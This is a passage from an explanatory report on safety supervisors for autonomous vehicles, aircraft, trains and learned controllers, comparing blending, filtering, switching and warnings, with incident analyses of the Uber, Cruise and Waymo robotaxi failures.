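Commands can also cancel and leave the system stuck. Suppose a learned controller keeps commanding a drone to accelerate towards a fence at 2 m/s², while the backup commands the same acceleration away from it. With *β* = 0.5 per metre, *σ* reaches one half at 1.4 m from the fence. The two commands cancel there, so a drone at rest stays put, although neither controller alone would hold it there. A drone that arrives with some speed sways back and forth around this point about every six seconds, because the blended command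 acts like a spring with very little damping.

The blend can also prevent safe work. If the task is to hover 1 m from the fence, the learned controller commands no acceleration once the drone gets there, but the blend adds 61% of the backup's command and pushes the drone away. A filter would allow the hovering because a stationary drone's spare distance does not shrink.

Optimising filters can also create unwanted resting points. A robot whose goal lies directly behind a pillar may drive up to the pillar and stop, because the filter removes the forward part of every command and the controller never steers around the pillar. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) analyses filters with a single straight-line limit, added to controllers that are stable without them. Depending on how the filtered and unfiltered behaviour combine, such a system may still settle at its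 target, stop elsewhere, or move away without bound while staying on the safe side of the limit.

Engineers can sometimes design the main controller to avoid this stalling. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a controller that keeps the system safe and stable without ever activating the filter. But the result covers linear systems, and a neural network is generally not a linear controller. The safety guarantee holds for any learned controller, but whether the filtered system reaches its goal depends on the controller, so engineers may have to retest for stalling after retraining.

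### Full acceleration against full braking

Van Wijk and colleagues tested a blend of two controllers in a simulation designed to make them conflict. An object moves along a line and must not cross zero. The main controller always accelerates it towards zero at +1, the strongest command available, and the backup always accelerates it away at −1.

At first the blend and an optimising filter behave alike. Near the boundary the filter settles, but the blend oscillates as its weight shifts between the two opposing commands. Both keep the object on the safe side, so a test that counted only boundary violations would give them the same score.

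Van Wijk and colleagues propose a compromise called optimal interpolation. It still mixes the same two commands, but at each moment uses the smallest *σ* that meets the barrier condition. For the vehicle whose controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² with 20 m to spare, this gives *σ* = 0.64 instead of the blend's 0.37, and the mixed command is −2.5 m/s², the same as the filter's. For the vehicle already braking at 3 m/s², *σ* is 0.

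They then simulated an aircraft flying at 200 m/s whose controller tried to push it through a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not cross. Its backup was a level turn. With the blend, *σ* switched between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rolled back and forth along the fence. With either the filter or the interpolation, it flew smoothly along the fence. The interpolation needed 24 equations per cycle instead of 72 and computed its answer directly from a formula, without searching for a solution. This matters for certification because the rules for some systems may exclude software that solves a large optimisation problem in flight.

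When there are several commands, the interpolation has less freedom than the filter because a single *σ* moves them all towards the backup together. For example, an aircraft has separate commands for roll and pull. If only the roll command is dangerous, the interpolation changes the pull as well. The evidence is also limited to simulations in which the model was exact.

### Chattering and the case for a plain switch

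The vehicle example shows why both switches and filters can chatter (change a command rapidly and repeatedly) near a boundary.

If the measured distance is wrong by up to 0.5 m and the error changes at every reading, a supervisor that switches between +2 and −5 m/s² at a single threshold can make the command jump by 7 m/s² from one reading to the next. The same error shifts the filter's limit by up to 2.5*γ*/*v*. With *γ* = 0.5, the shift is only 0.06 m/s² at 20 m/s but 1.25 m/s² at 1 m/s. With *γ* = 2, it is 5 m/s² at 1 m/s, as much as full braking. The filter is therefore smooth at high speed but can become jerky as the vehicle slowly approaches its limit.

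A switch has only two states, so hysteresis or a minimum dwell time can stop most of its chattering. Lowering *γ* can make a filter's corrections less abrupt, but the filter then intervenes earlier.

Jäger and colleagues prefer a plain switch, partly because filters chatter. A filter also has to find its command within a fixed time, which is hard to guarantee when the command affects the motion in a complicated, nonlinear way. Its calculation covers only the present moment, so it can lead the system into a state where no command satisfies all the limits. Finding a valid *h* for a nonlinear system with limited actuators remains an open problem in general.

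They object to blending because it takes more effort to certify. With a switch, engineers can analyse the backup alone and prove that it recovers from every state in which it may take over. A blend creates a different mixture at every value of *σ*, and engineers must analyse the mixture across the whole range of states to prove that it is both stable and safe. To make the proof work, engineers may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary, which reduces performance.

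The short safety proof above does not contradict this, because it shows only that a blended system stays within its limits. It does not rule out swaying, stalling or actuator wear within those limits.

Jäger and colleagues designed a switching system that does most of the calculation in advance and lets the supervisor choose among several verified backups. They tested it in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot that followed paths with a controller trained to imitate examples. The decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than 10% of the control period, which shows that switching can run fast enough on a small computer. They base their case against filters and blends on a review of earlier work, so it does not show how much worse either would have performed on the same robot.

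### A blend on a fighter jet

In September 2024, a team working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a blended supervisor on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to test autonomous flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test points in five flights. To their knowledge, these flights were the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

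A human pilot, not a learned controller, supplied the commands in all these tests. AI agents flew the same aircraft in close-range combat exercises against a human-piloted F-16 in 2023 and 2024, according to *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercept* (Bailey, 2026). The blend would calculate *h* the same way with an AI agent in control, but an agent might issue faster or stranger commands than the test pilot did.

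The supervisor used the exponential formula for *σ*. Its backup was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. The supervisor limited the load factor (the g-force felt by the pilot) more simply, by cutting off any command outside the permitted range.

| Limits enforced | What the pilot tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the range, but the measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g |
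| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with a mild bobbing motion near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then kept rolling towards it | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed outside |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about 5° down | The aircraft banked to about 60° and pulled up, respecting both limits |
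| Geofence, altitude floor and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, once for ten minutes | The fence and floor held, with slight overshoots in load |

In one of the combined tests, control passed back and forth between the pilot and the supervisor. About 100 seconds in, as the jet approached the fence, the supervisor gradually took over and banked it to 75° until it flew parallel to the fence. For roughly the next half minute, the pilot tried to bank towards the fence and the supervisor prevented it. The pilot regained control by steering away at about 150 seconds, then rolled the other way and turned hard at the fence again with the nose down. The supervisor intervened again at about 180 seconds. As the jet reached the altitude floor, the pilot pulled hard, and the supervisor allowed the climb but limited the commanded load to 4 g.

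The pilot's authority varied between tests. In the altitude test, *σ* stayed below 1 and fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit. At the geofence, *σ* stayed close to 1 for about 25 seconds, so the pilot had almost no influence. A continuous supervisor can therefore take over almost completely, although it does so gradually.

The bobbing near the altitude limits is a milder form of the oscillation that van Wijk and colleagues found in simulation. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced it by giving the backup more weight near the limits, but they chose to preserve the pilot's authority. They also found that the supervisor began to act relatively far from the altitude floor.

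A stronger backup would allow the monitor to act later. The radius of a level turn is *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is speed, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *φ* is the bank angle. At 200 m/s, a 45° bank gives a radius of 4.1 km, so an aircraft flying straight at a fence must begin turning at least that far away, about 20 seconds before it would cross. A 75° bank shortens the radius to 1.1 km but raises the load from 1.4 to 3.9 g, just inside the 4 g limit used in the tests.

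The load overshoots occurred because the simplified model represented the aircraft's response to a command as a simple lag, while the real response is more complex. Setting the limit slightly below 4 g would have kept the load from exceeding 4 g. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, and the supervisor had no limit on that. Like ETCS, it protects only the quantities that engineers have set limits for.

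The results are good evidence that a blend can restrain a determined human pilot on a real jet, at least within these limits. The altitude floor was artificial and far above the ground, so an error would not have caused a crash. No comparison flight used an optimising filter or a plain switch. Singletary heads a company that turns such methods into products.

### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS, introduced in the first section, instead leaves the pilot of an ordinary F-16 in full control until the last moment, then takes over completely and pulls up at 5 g.

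Its designers used an experiment to decide how long to wait. In a 1995 study described by Hobbs and colleagues, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground. From the results they set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that left counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

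An aircraft diving at 30° and 200 m/s loses 100 m of height every second, or 150 m in 1.5 seconds. A blend that began ten seconds before the recovery point would start a kilometre above it. Fighter pilots often dive that low on purpose, and the blend would then oppose the pilot's inputs even though the pilot was flying correctly.

The priorities that the designers ranked above preventing collisions led to detailed requirements:

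| Priority | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | The pilot can interrupt a recovery. The system stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a part it depends on has failed |
| Do not interfere | The system stays inactive during landing. The pilot can turn it off, or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying |

The manoeuvre's simplicity also helped pilots accept the system. The manoeuvre matches what they learn in training, so they can predict what the aircraft will do. A blend is harder to predict because the same stick movement has a different effect at each distance from the limit.

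*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an earlier count by the laboratory. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to crashes in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. The F-35 received the technology in 2019.

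This record is much stronger evidence than 14 test points, since it comes from years of operation and real emergencies. But the count of saves leaves out needless recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't be used to calculate the rate of either error. It also doesn't show that a last-moment takeover is better than a blend in general, because the two systems do different jobs. Auto GCAS rescues an aircraft from a rare emergency and then returns control. The VISTA supervisor let the pilot fly along a boundary for long periods, which would have been impossible if every contact had triggered a full recovery manoeuvre.

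Some of the reasons for waiting also depend on having a human pilot. A learned controller cannot switch off a supervisor that interferes too often, unless its designers allow it to, and the supervisor does not need to use familiar manoeuvres to win a pilot's trust. However, an early correction still reduces the controller's performance, and its operators may turn the supervisor off themselves.

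## When does a warning help?

A supervisor that only warns leaves the controller with full authority, so the warning's effect depends on its recipient. In the 2016 F-16 incident, the cockpit alarms worked but the pilot was unconscious, so Auto GCAS was necessary. A warning is useful only if the recipient is able and willing to act, has enough time, can tell from the message what to do, and has seen few enough false alarms to still believe it.

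### Enough time

A half-second delay in braking can determine how severe a crash is. A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 52 m to stop. If the driver brakes half a second too late to avoid a stationary obstacle, the car is 12.5 m short of the distance it needs and hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, compared early and late warnings in a driving simulator. Compared with no warning, a late warning reduced distracted drivers' collisions by 50.0% and an early one by 80.7%. Warned drivers released the accelerator sooner, but they did not move to the brake faster or brake harder. Making the warning louder had no systematic effect. Some drivers did not respond to the warning at all, and the researchers feared that nuisance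 alarms in real cars would cause more drivers not to respond.

A warning can help before the danger is fully visible. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed dashcam videos to 46 drivers, who pressed a key to indicate which side a hazard was on. When three beeps started half a second before the hazard began to develop, drivers responded an average of 77 ms after it began. When the beeps started as the hazard began, drivers took 289 ms. The earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about 3%.

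### Graded against single warnings

A monitor that warns earlier also warns more often, and frequent loud alarms are annoying. Graded warnings are meant to allow early warnings with less annoyance by starting with a mild signal and saving the intrusive one for imminent danger.

Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (2004), compared graded and single-stage warnings with 40 drivers in a simulator. Each driver followed another car at 55 mph through three 15-minute drives while using a voice-operated email system. The car in front braked 21 times. Half of the drivers had a graded warning, which responded to all 21 events and grew stronger with the severity of the braking. The other half had a single-stage warning, which responded only to the three severe braking events. Within each half, ten drivers heard the warning and ten felt it through a vibrating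 seat. All 40 drivers also saw it on a screen.

Only the last event put drivers on a collision course. Seven of the 20 drivers with the single warning crashed, compared with three of the 20 with the graded one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.144). Averaged over all events, the graded warning increased drivers' safety margin, measured as how many seconds they were from a collision, only from 5.15 to 5.18 s. The improvement was concentrated in the last event, where it was substantial.

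In other events, the car in front braked briefly and sped up again, so the driver did not need to brake.

| Response when no braking was needed | Graded warning | Single warning |
|---|---|---|
| No slowing | 24 (9%) | 116 (41%) |
| Slowing as if the driver had only released the accelerator | 245 (89%) | 150 (54%) |
| Cautious braking | 7 (3%) | 12 (4%) |
| Moderate braking | 0 | 2 (1%) |

Drivers with the single warning braked needlessly twice as often as those with the graded warning, but needless braking was rare in both groups. The larger difference was that drivers with the graded warning nearly always eased off, partly because they received a warning every time, while the single warning sounded only when the car ahead braked severely. Easing off has little downside and leaves the driver better prepared if the car ahead brakes harder.

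In a second experiment, 20 other drivers tried all four warnings and ranked them from 1 to 4 on trust and on annoyance, with 4 the highest.

| Average rank | Graded, seat | Single, seat | Graded, sound | Single, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.06 | 2.75 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Annoyance | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.88 | 3.31 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that drivers trusted graded warnings more. The trust rankings support this only weakly, since switching from sound to vibration changed the rankings much more than adding grades did. The graded warnings came more often but do not seem to have annoyed drivers more. But each driver used the system for only about an hour, and the researchers caution that months of use might give different results.

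Graded warnings also helped in an earlier experiment by General Motors and Delphi, though more stages were not always better. *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test Warning Cue Implementation Summary Report* (2002), published by the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes 80 drivers who believed they were judging the realism of a simulator. After about 12 minutes, a parked police car drew their attention just as the car in front braked hard. Drivers whose windscreen display had two or three warning stages braked sooner than drivers with no display, but those with one stage did not brake significantly sooner. A third stage did not improve braking further, although drivers preferred that display, in which a picture of a car grew larger as the danger rose. A display that showed the danger on a five-step scale was no better than no display, and drivers found it more annoying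 than the simpler ones.

Shariatmadari (2024), in *Comparing 2-level and 3-level graded collision warning systems under distracted driving conditions*, found that 40 drivers in a simulator responded faster and crashed less with three warning levels than with two. The thesis had no group with a single warning, so it cannot show how much grading itself contributed.

The clearest contrary result concerns trust. *Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies for Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Li and Huang, 2022) compared one and two warning stages on a windscreen display with 30 drivers aged 21 to 31. The two-stage version gave a first warning when a collision was 5 s away at the current speeds and a stronger one at 3 s, while the single-stage version started at 3 s. Drivers with two stages braked sooner and kept a larger margin, but they rated the system less useful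 and trusted it less. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of warnings.

Their figures also suggest that the two-stage version's whole advantage came from warning drivers earlier. Measured from the 5 s point, drivers braked after 0.49 s with two stages and 0.73 s with one. But the single warning appeared about 0.28 s after that point, a gap that was only this short because the car in front was braking hard and the time to collision was shrinking fast. Measured from when their own warning appeared, drivers took 0.49 s with two stages and 0.46 s with one.

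The other comparisons have the same weakness, because their graded warnings also started earlier than the single ones, and none tested a single warning that began as early as the mild stage. They are therefore good evidence for warning early but weaker evidence for grading. The case for grading is that drivers may tolerate an early signal only if it is mild. Even then, they may not want it in every situation. Matsuoka tested early notifications and found designs that were both safe and acceptable when the collision risk was high or medium, but none when it was low.

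### A clear message and few false alarms

A mild signal is useful only if people can tell it from an urgent one. General Motors and Delphi added a vibrating seat to one of their displays, and only two of the ten drivers who had it reported noticing the vibration. A vibrating seat worked as well as a sound in the 2004 experiment, so the problem was probably General Motors and Delphi's particular signal, not vibration in general. In later experiments, NHTSA identified which properties make people hear a signal as an alarm rather than a less urgent message.

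Even a clear signal can become useless if it is often wrong. In a second experiment, Song and Wolfe added videos without a hazard, so that some beeps were false alarms. Each driver in one group heard 100 beeps, 20 of them false. In another group, half the beeps were false. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps, so a 20% rate of false alarms was apparently enough to remove the clear benefit seen when every beep was genuine.

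The task was easier than driving, which may have hidden some benefit. The drivers had nothing to distract them and located about 93% of the hazards correctly, which left little room for improvement. The hazards were also less frequent than in the first experiment, so false alarms may not explain the whole change.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on its cause. In simulator tests, random alarms reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while unnecessary alarms with a visible cause did not. This may explain why the nuisance alarms in the 2004 experiment did so little damage. The car in front had braked, so the driver could see what had set off the warning.

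Collision warnings seem to help on real roads, where most are not followed by a crash. Song and Wolfe cite studies of police records in which cars with forward collision warning had fewer crashes. They also cite a road study in which drivers responded faster with the warnings but followed other cars more closely, which offsets part of the gain.

### Advice, a soft limit and a hard limit

A clear and timely warning doesn't help a driver who is speeding on purpose, because the driver already knows. Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA), formerly called Intelligent Speed Adaptation, lets us compare warning such drivers with restraining them. It checks the car's speed against the local limit, which it typically gets from satellite positioning and a digital map. *Speed limit adherence and its effect on road safety and climate change* and Carsten's *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits*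 both distinguish three strengths of intervention.

| Type | What the car does at the speed limit | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Warns the driver | Ignore the warning |
| Voluntary | Holds the speed down through the engine and sometimes the brakes | Override the limit at will |
| Mandatory | Holds the speed down in the same way | Drive at or below the limit |

British researchers tested voluntary intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) in converted cars on public roads. Carsten reports that on roads with a 70 mph limit, ISA curbed very fast driving but barely changed slower driving. It therefore reduced the speeds that mattered most, even though drivers could override it. Drivers also became less inclined to speed, and according to the Global Highways version of the article, *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits*, this lasted after the researchers switched the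 system off.

The estimates of crashes prevented are forecasts. Carsten and Tate, in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, predicted that mandatory ISA in every vehicle in Britain would prevent 20% of injury accidents and 37% of fatal ones. If the limit also fell in bad weather or heavy traffic, the figures would rise to 36% and 59%. Adapting the limit to the conditions would thus increase the predicted benefit of enforcing the posted limit by more than half.

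SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, considers intervening intelligent speed assistance (ISA) much more effective than advisory ISA, but says the benefit also depends on how many vehicles have the system and how much their drivers speed now. A weaker system that most buyers accept could therefore prevent more crashes than a stronger one that few cars have.

EU law settles for the weaker end. The General Safety Regulation of 2019 has applied to new cars in general since July 2024, and its detailed rules let manufacturers choose from four kinds of response:

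- a visual signal followed by a sound
- a visual signal followed by a vibration
- an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot
- automatic speed control

The driver must be able to exceed the limit with all of them, and can switch the system off until the car next starts. A car that only beeps and a car that slows itself both comply, although the evidence suggests that their effects on speed differ considerably.

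### An alarm that drivers cancelled by habit

The Automatic Warning System (AWS) on Britain's railways is a stronger safeguard against inattentive drivers than a beep, but it has still failed. A magnet on the track shortly before a signal triggers a bell in the cab if the signal is green and a horn if it is yellow or red. If the driver does not press a button within a few seconds of the horn, the brakes come on. Pressing the button silences the horn, prevents the braking and displays a black and yellow disc as a reminder.

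Some trains sound a horn before a yellow or red signal and brake unless the driver presses a button. This works well if the driver is unconscious, but a driver who is awake and has misread the signal can cancel the braking with one press. The horn sounds the same for yellow, which permits the train to continue, and for red, which does not. A driver on a busy line who heard it 50 times a shift and worked 200 shifts a year would press the button 10,000 times a year, and nearly all of those presses would be followed by nothing worse than ordinary braking. Pressing the button becomes a habit, and the press no longer proves that the driver has understood the signal.

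On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with an express, killing 31 people. The driver had cancelled the horn of the Automatic Warning System (AWS) and continued to accelerate. Lord Cullen's 2001 inquiry report concluded that he probably believed the signal allowed him to proceed, because it was hard to see and the sun was low. He died in the crash, so nobody can establish whether he cancelled the horn out of habit. But if he thought the signal was yellow, he would have expected the horn, and hearing it could not have revealed his mistake, because AWS sounds the same horn for yellow and red.

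Removing the alarm does not solve the problem. Two years earlier, on the same line, an express passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train, killing seven people. John Uff's official inquiry (2000) found that the express was running with its AWS switched off because of a fault. Its driver had missed the preceding caution signals, and no horn alerted him to them.

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which Britain's railways had installed widely by the end of 2003, added an intervention that the driver cannot cancel in advance. A transmitter at the signal triggers the brakes if a train passes it at red. A pair of transmitters before the signal does the same if a train approaches a red too fast. The train starts a timer at the first transmitter and brakes if it reaches the second before the time is up. With a one-second timer and transmitters 20 m apart, for example, a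 train brakes if it is travelling faster than 20 m/s.

Pressing the AWS button does not affect the TPWS check, so TPWS protects mistaken and unconscious drivers equally. It is also silent unless the train is about to break a rule, so it does not give drivers another routine alarm. It is cheaper and less complete than ETCS because it checks speed only at fixed points and covers only selected signals. A fast train may still run past the red signal before it stops.

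### When the recipient is somewhere else

The people in the collision warning experiments were already at the wheel of a simulator or watching a video of the road. A remote operator supervising several machines has to notice which one needs help and understand its surroundings before acting, possibly over a delayed video link. These results therefore probably overstate how quickly a remote operator would respond. Takeover requests in automated cars raise a similar problem, which the section on dangerous stops covers.

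A remote operator may also be busy with another alarm. Suppose one person supervises 50 robots, each of which calls for help every two hours on average, and a call takes two minutes. The operator receives 25 calls an hour and is busy for 50 minutes of it. Ten minutes seem to remain, but the calls arrive at random and queue up. In the standard model of a single queue, the average wait is

wait = (calls per hour / calls the operator could handle per hour) / (calls the operator could handle per hour − calls per hour)

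which gives (25/30) / (30 − 25) = 1/6 of an hour, or ten minutes. If better monitors halve the number of calls, the average wait falls to less than a minute and a half. False alarms therefore delay help for robots that need it, even if the operator takes every alarm seriously.

A remote warning can therefore help a robot that has already stopped somewhere safe, as in Zhong and colleagues' fallback ladder, but not one that is about to hit something. There is little evidence on how well this works. The practitioners' survey in the first section found that notifying an operator was the most common response to a violation, but it did not establish how often the operator prevented harm.

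A program can respond to a warning within milliseconds, and its response does not weaken after repeated alarms. But it needs an input for the warning and a rule for responding to it. A neural network that never received the warning in training has not learned to slow down in response. Engineers must either train the network to respond or add ordinary code that carries out the response, and in the second case the warning acts as a restriction.

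Confirming a warning is as weak a safeguard here as pressing the AWS button. In Negri's warehouse design, a confirmation shows only that the stop command arrived. The supervisor can check directly whether the robot is braking. If a vehicle at 20 m/s should start braking at 2 m/s² within 0.2 s of a warning, its speed should have fallen by 0.6 m/s after half a second. If it has not, the supervisor can brake after the vehicle has travelled 10 m. ETCS gives a passenger train's driver nine seconds to respond, in which time a vehicle at the same speed would travel 180 m.

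## What happens when stopping is itself dangerous?

Most of the supervisors described so far use a stop as their final intervention. A car that stops on the road may block a junction, and if it brakes hard, the car behind may hit it. A supervisor for an automated car therefore has to determine whether stopping is safe. It can err by braking too late, moving off again too soon or waiting too long.

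### Uber: a second without braking

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s), with one operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

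The automated driving system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a crash required more than that, the system treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert her that an emergency had begun.

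If the hazard was still there after one second, the system calculated whether braking within its limits could avoid the crash. If so, it braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian. The system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
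| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 mph | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | The system classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | The system classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | The system predicted that the "bicycle" would be fully in the car's path. Steering around it was no longer possible, and the suppression of braking began |
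| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The suppression ended, the alert sounded, and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system took over four seconds to recognise the danger because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed. Without that history, it could not determine that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. No braking rule could have corrected these errors, but the suppression then used up most of the remaining time.

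According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at 8.4 m/s². A second later, less than 4 m remained, and stopping would have required about 46 m/s², several times what a road car can achieve. The rule made this outcome likely because a situation counted as an emergency only if it already exceeded the system's limits, and a second without braking makes such a situation worse unless the other person moves out of the way.

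Local police calculated that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road. The next table uses the recorded speeds to estimate the effect of braking from 1.2 seconds before the impact, with the pedestrian still in the car's path.

| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 17 m/s (63 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², growing by 5 m/s² each second | about 14 m/s (50 km/h) |
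| 7 m/s² at once | about 8 m/s (28 km/h) |
| 9 m/s² at once | The car stops just short |

Real brakes take a fraction of a second to build up force, so the last two rows are optimistic. Even so, they show that the limit on how quickly braking could increase had a larger effect than the limit on how hard the car could brake. Uber's engineers had applied limits chosen for a smooth ride to an emergency.

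Braking too late to stop can also prevent a crash, because the car arrives later and the pedestrian may have walked clear. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which Uber's design switched off during automated driving. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. The simulated car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are a best case.

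Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. That was a reasonable concern. Its test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though these figures don't show whether needless braking caused any of the collisions. Uber's mistake was to guard against false alarms with a delay that also applied to real ones.

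The alert came too late for a person to act on. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had needed three seconds to take control after a routine alert. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but this one spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. Uber relied on her in the situations that the car's own braking could not handle, yet it rarely checked whether its operators were watching the road.

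After the crash, Uber changed the system to brake up to its limit even when braking can only make a collision less severe, and to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes. Uber also left Volvo's warning and emergency braking on during automated driving, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Cruise: moving off after a stop

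On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, according to Fortune (2024). Its software then classified the crash as a side impact, and the robotaxi started to pull over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

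Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the software failed to locate the pedestrian, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong. As a result, the car continued instead of making an emergency stop.

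Pulling over is a minimal risk manoeuvre and is often right after an ordinary side impact. A damaged car in a traffic lane blocks other vehicles and may be hit again, so moving it to the kerb makes everyone safer. But if a person is under the car, pulling over injures them again. The software chose its manoeuvre based on the type of crash, which it had misidentified.

Staying stopped would have been better even though the software had lost track of the woman. A stationary car blocks a lane until somebody moves it, whereas dragging a person does serious, irreversible harm within seconds. If such an injury is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane until someone has checked the car, then by the cost rule in the section on tolerance margins, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in 10,000. The software's data could not justify an estimate that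 low, because it had just detected a person in front of the car, registered an impact and failed to locate her afterwards.

Even at walking pace, a car covers 6 m in about four seconds, so a remote operator could hardly have corrected the mistake once the car was moving. The check has to happen before the car moves. After any impact near a person, a latch could hold the brakes until the software has located that person clear of the car or someone has looked. This would delay traffic after some harmless collisions, and it would need an exception for places where staying stopped is more dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

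The stop also made the event look less serious than it was. Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents that Fortune describes. Cruise later said that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met the next morning. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer who analysed both reports, adds that Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. Anyone evaluating a supervisor should record an intervention until the vehicle and the people around it are safe, which can be well after the vehicle first stops.

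### Waymo: waiting for an answer

Cruise's car should have waited for a person to check, but waiting can cause problems too. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm its choice before it crosses.

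Waymo had introduced these confirmations early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

The location of a waiting car mattered as much as the delay. According to Fortune (2025), some cars stopped at dark traffic lights with hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of a junction, where drivers had to swerve around them. Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

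The queueing example in the section on warnings assumed that calls arrive independently and that the operator can keep up with them. A power cut breaks both assumptions, because many cars send sensible requests at the same time and together these overwhelm the people answering them. Suppose 20 employees each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends five requests a minute. If a power cut raises this to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next request will take 15 minutes to reach an employee.

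Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for first responders. Fewer confirmations will shorten the queue of cars waiting for an employee's answer, but they also remove a check that might have caught a mistake. Waymo has not published how many cars waited, how long they waited, or how often an employee's answer changed what a car did, so outsiders cannot judge whether a shorter queue justifies losing that check.

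California's DMV and Public Utilities Commission, which issue robotaxi permits, said they were looking into the stoppage (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). The DMV was also drafting rules on the safety, accountability and responsiveness of remote drivers. Koopman said regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure.

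Extra staff would help only up to the size of emergency a company plans for. A car can also have a fallback that needs no answer. It could send its request before entering a junction rather than in the middle of one, and if no answer arrives within, say, 30 seconds, it could turn off its route and park. Unanswered requests would then reduce the number of trips the company completes but not increase the number of junctions its cars block.

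### Stoppages in 2026

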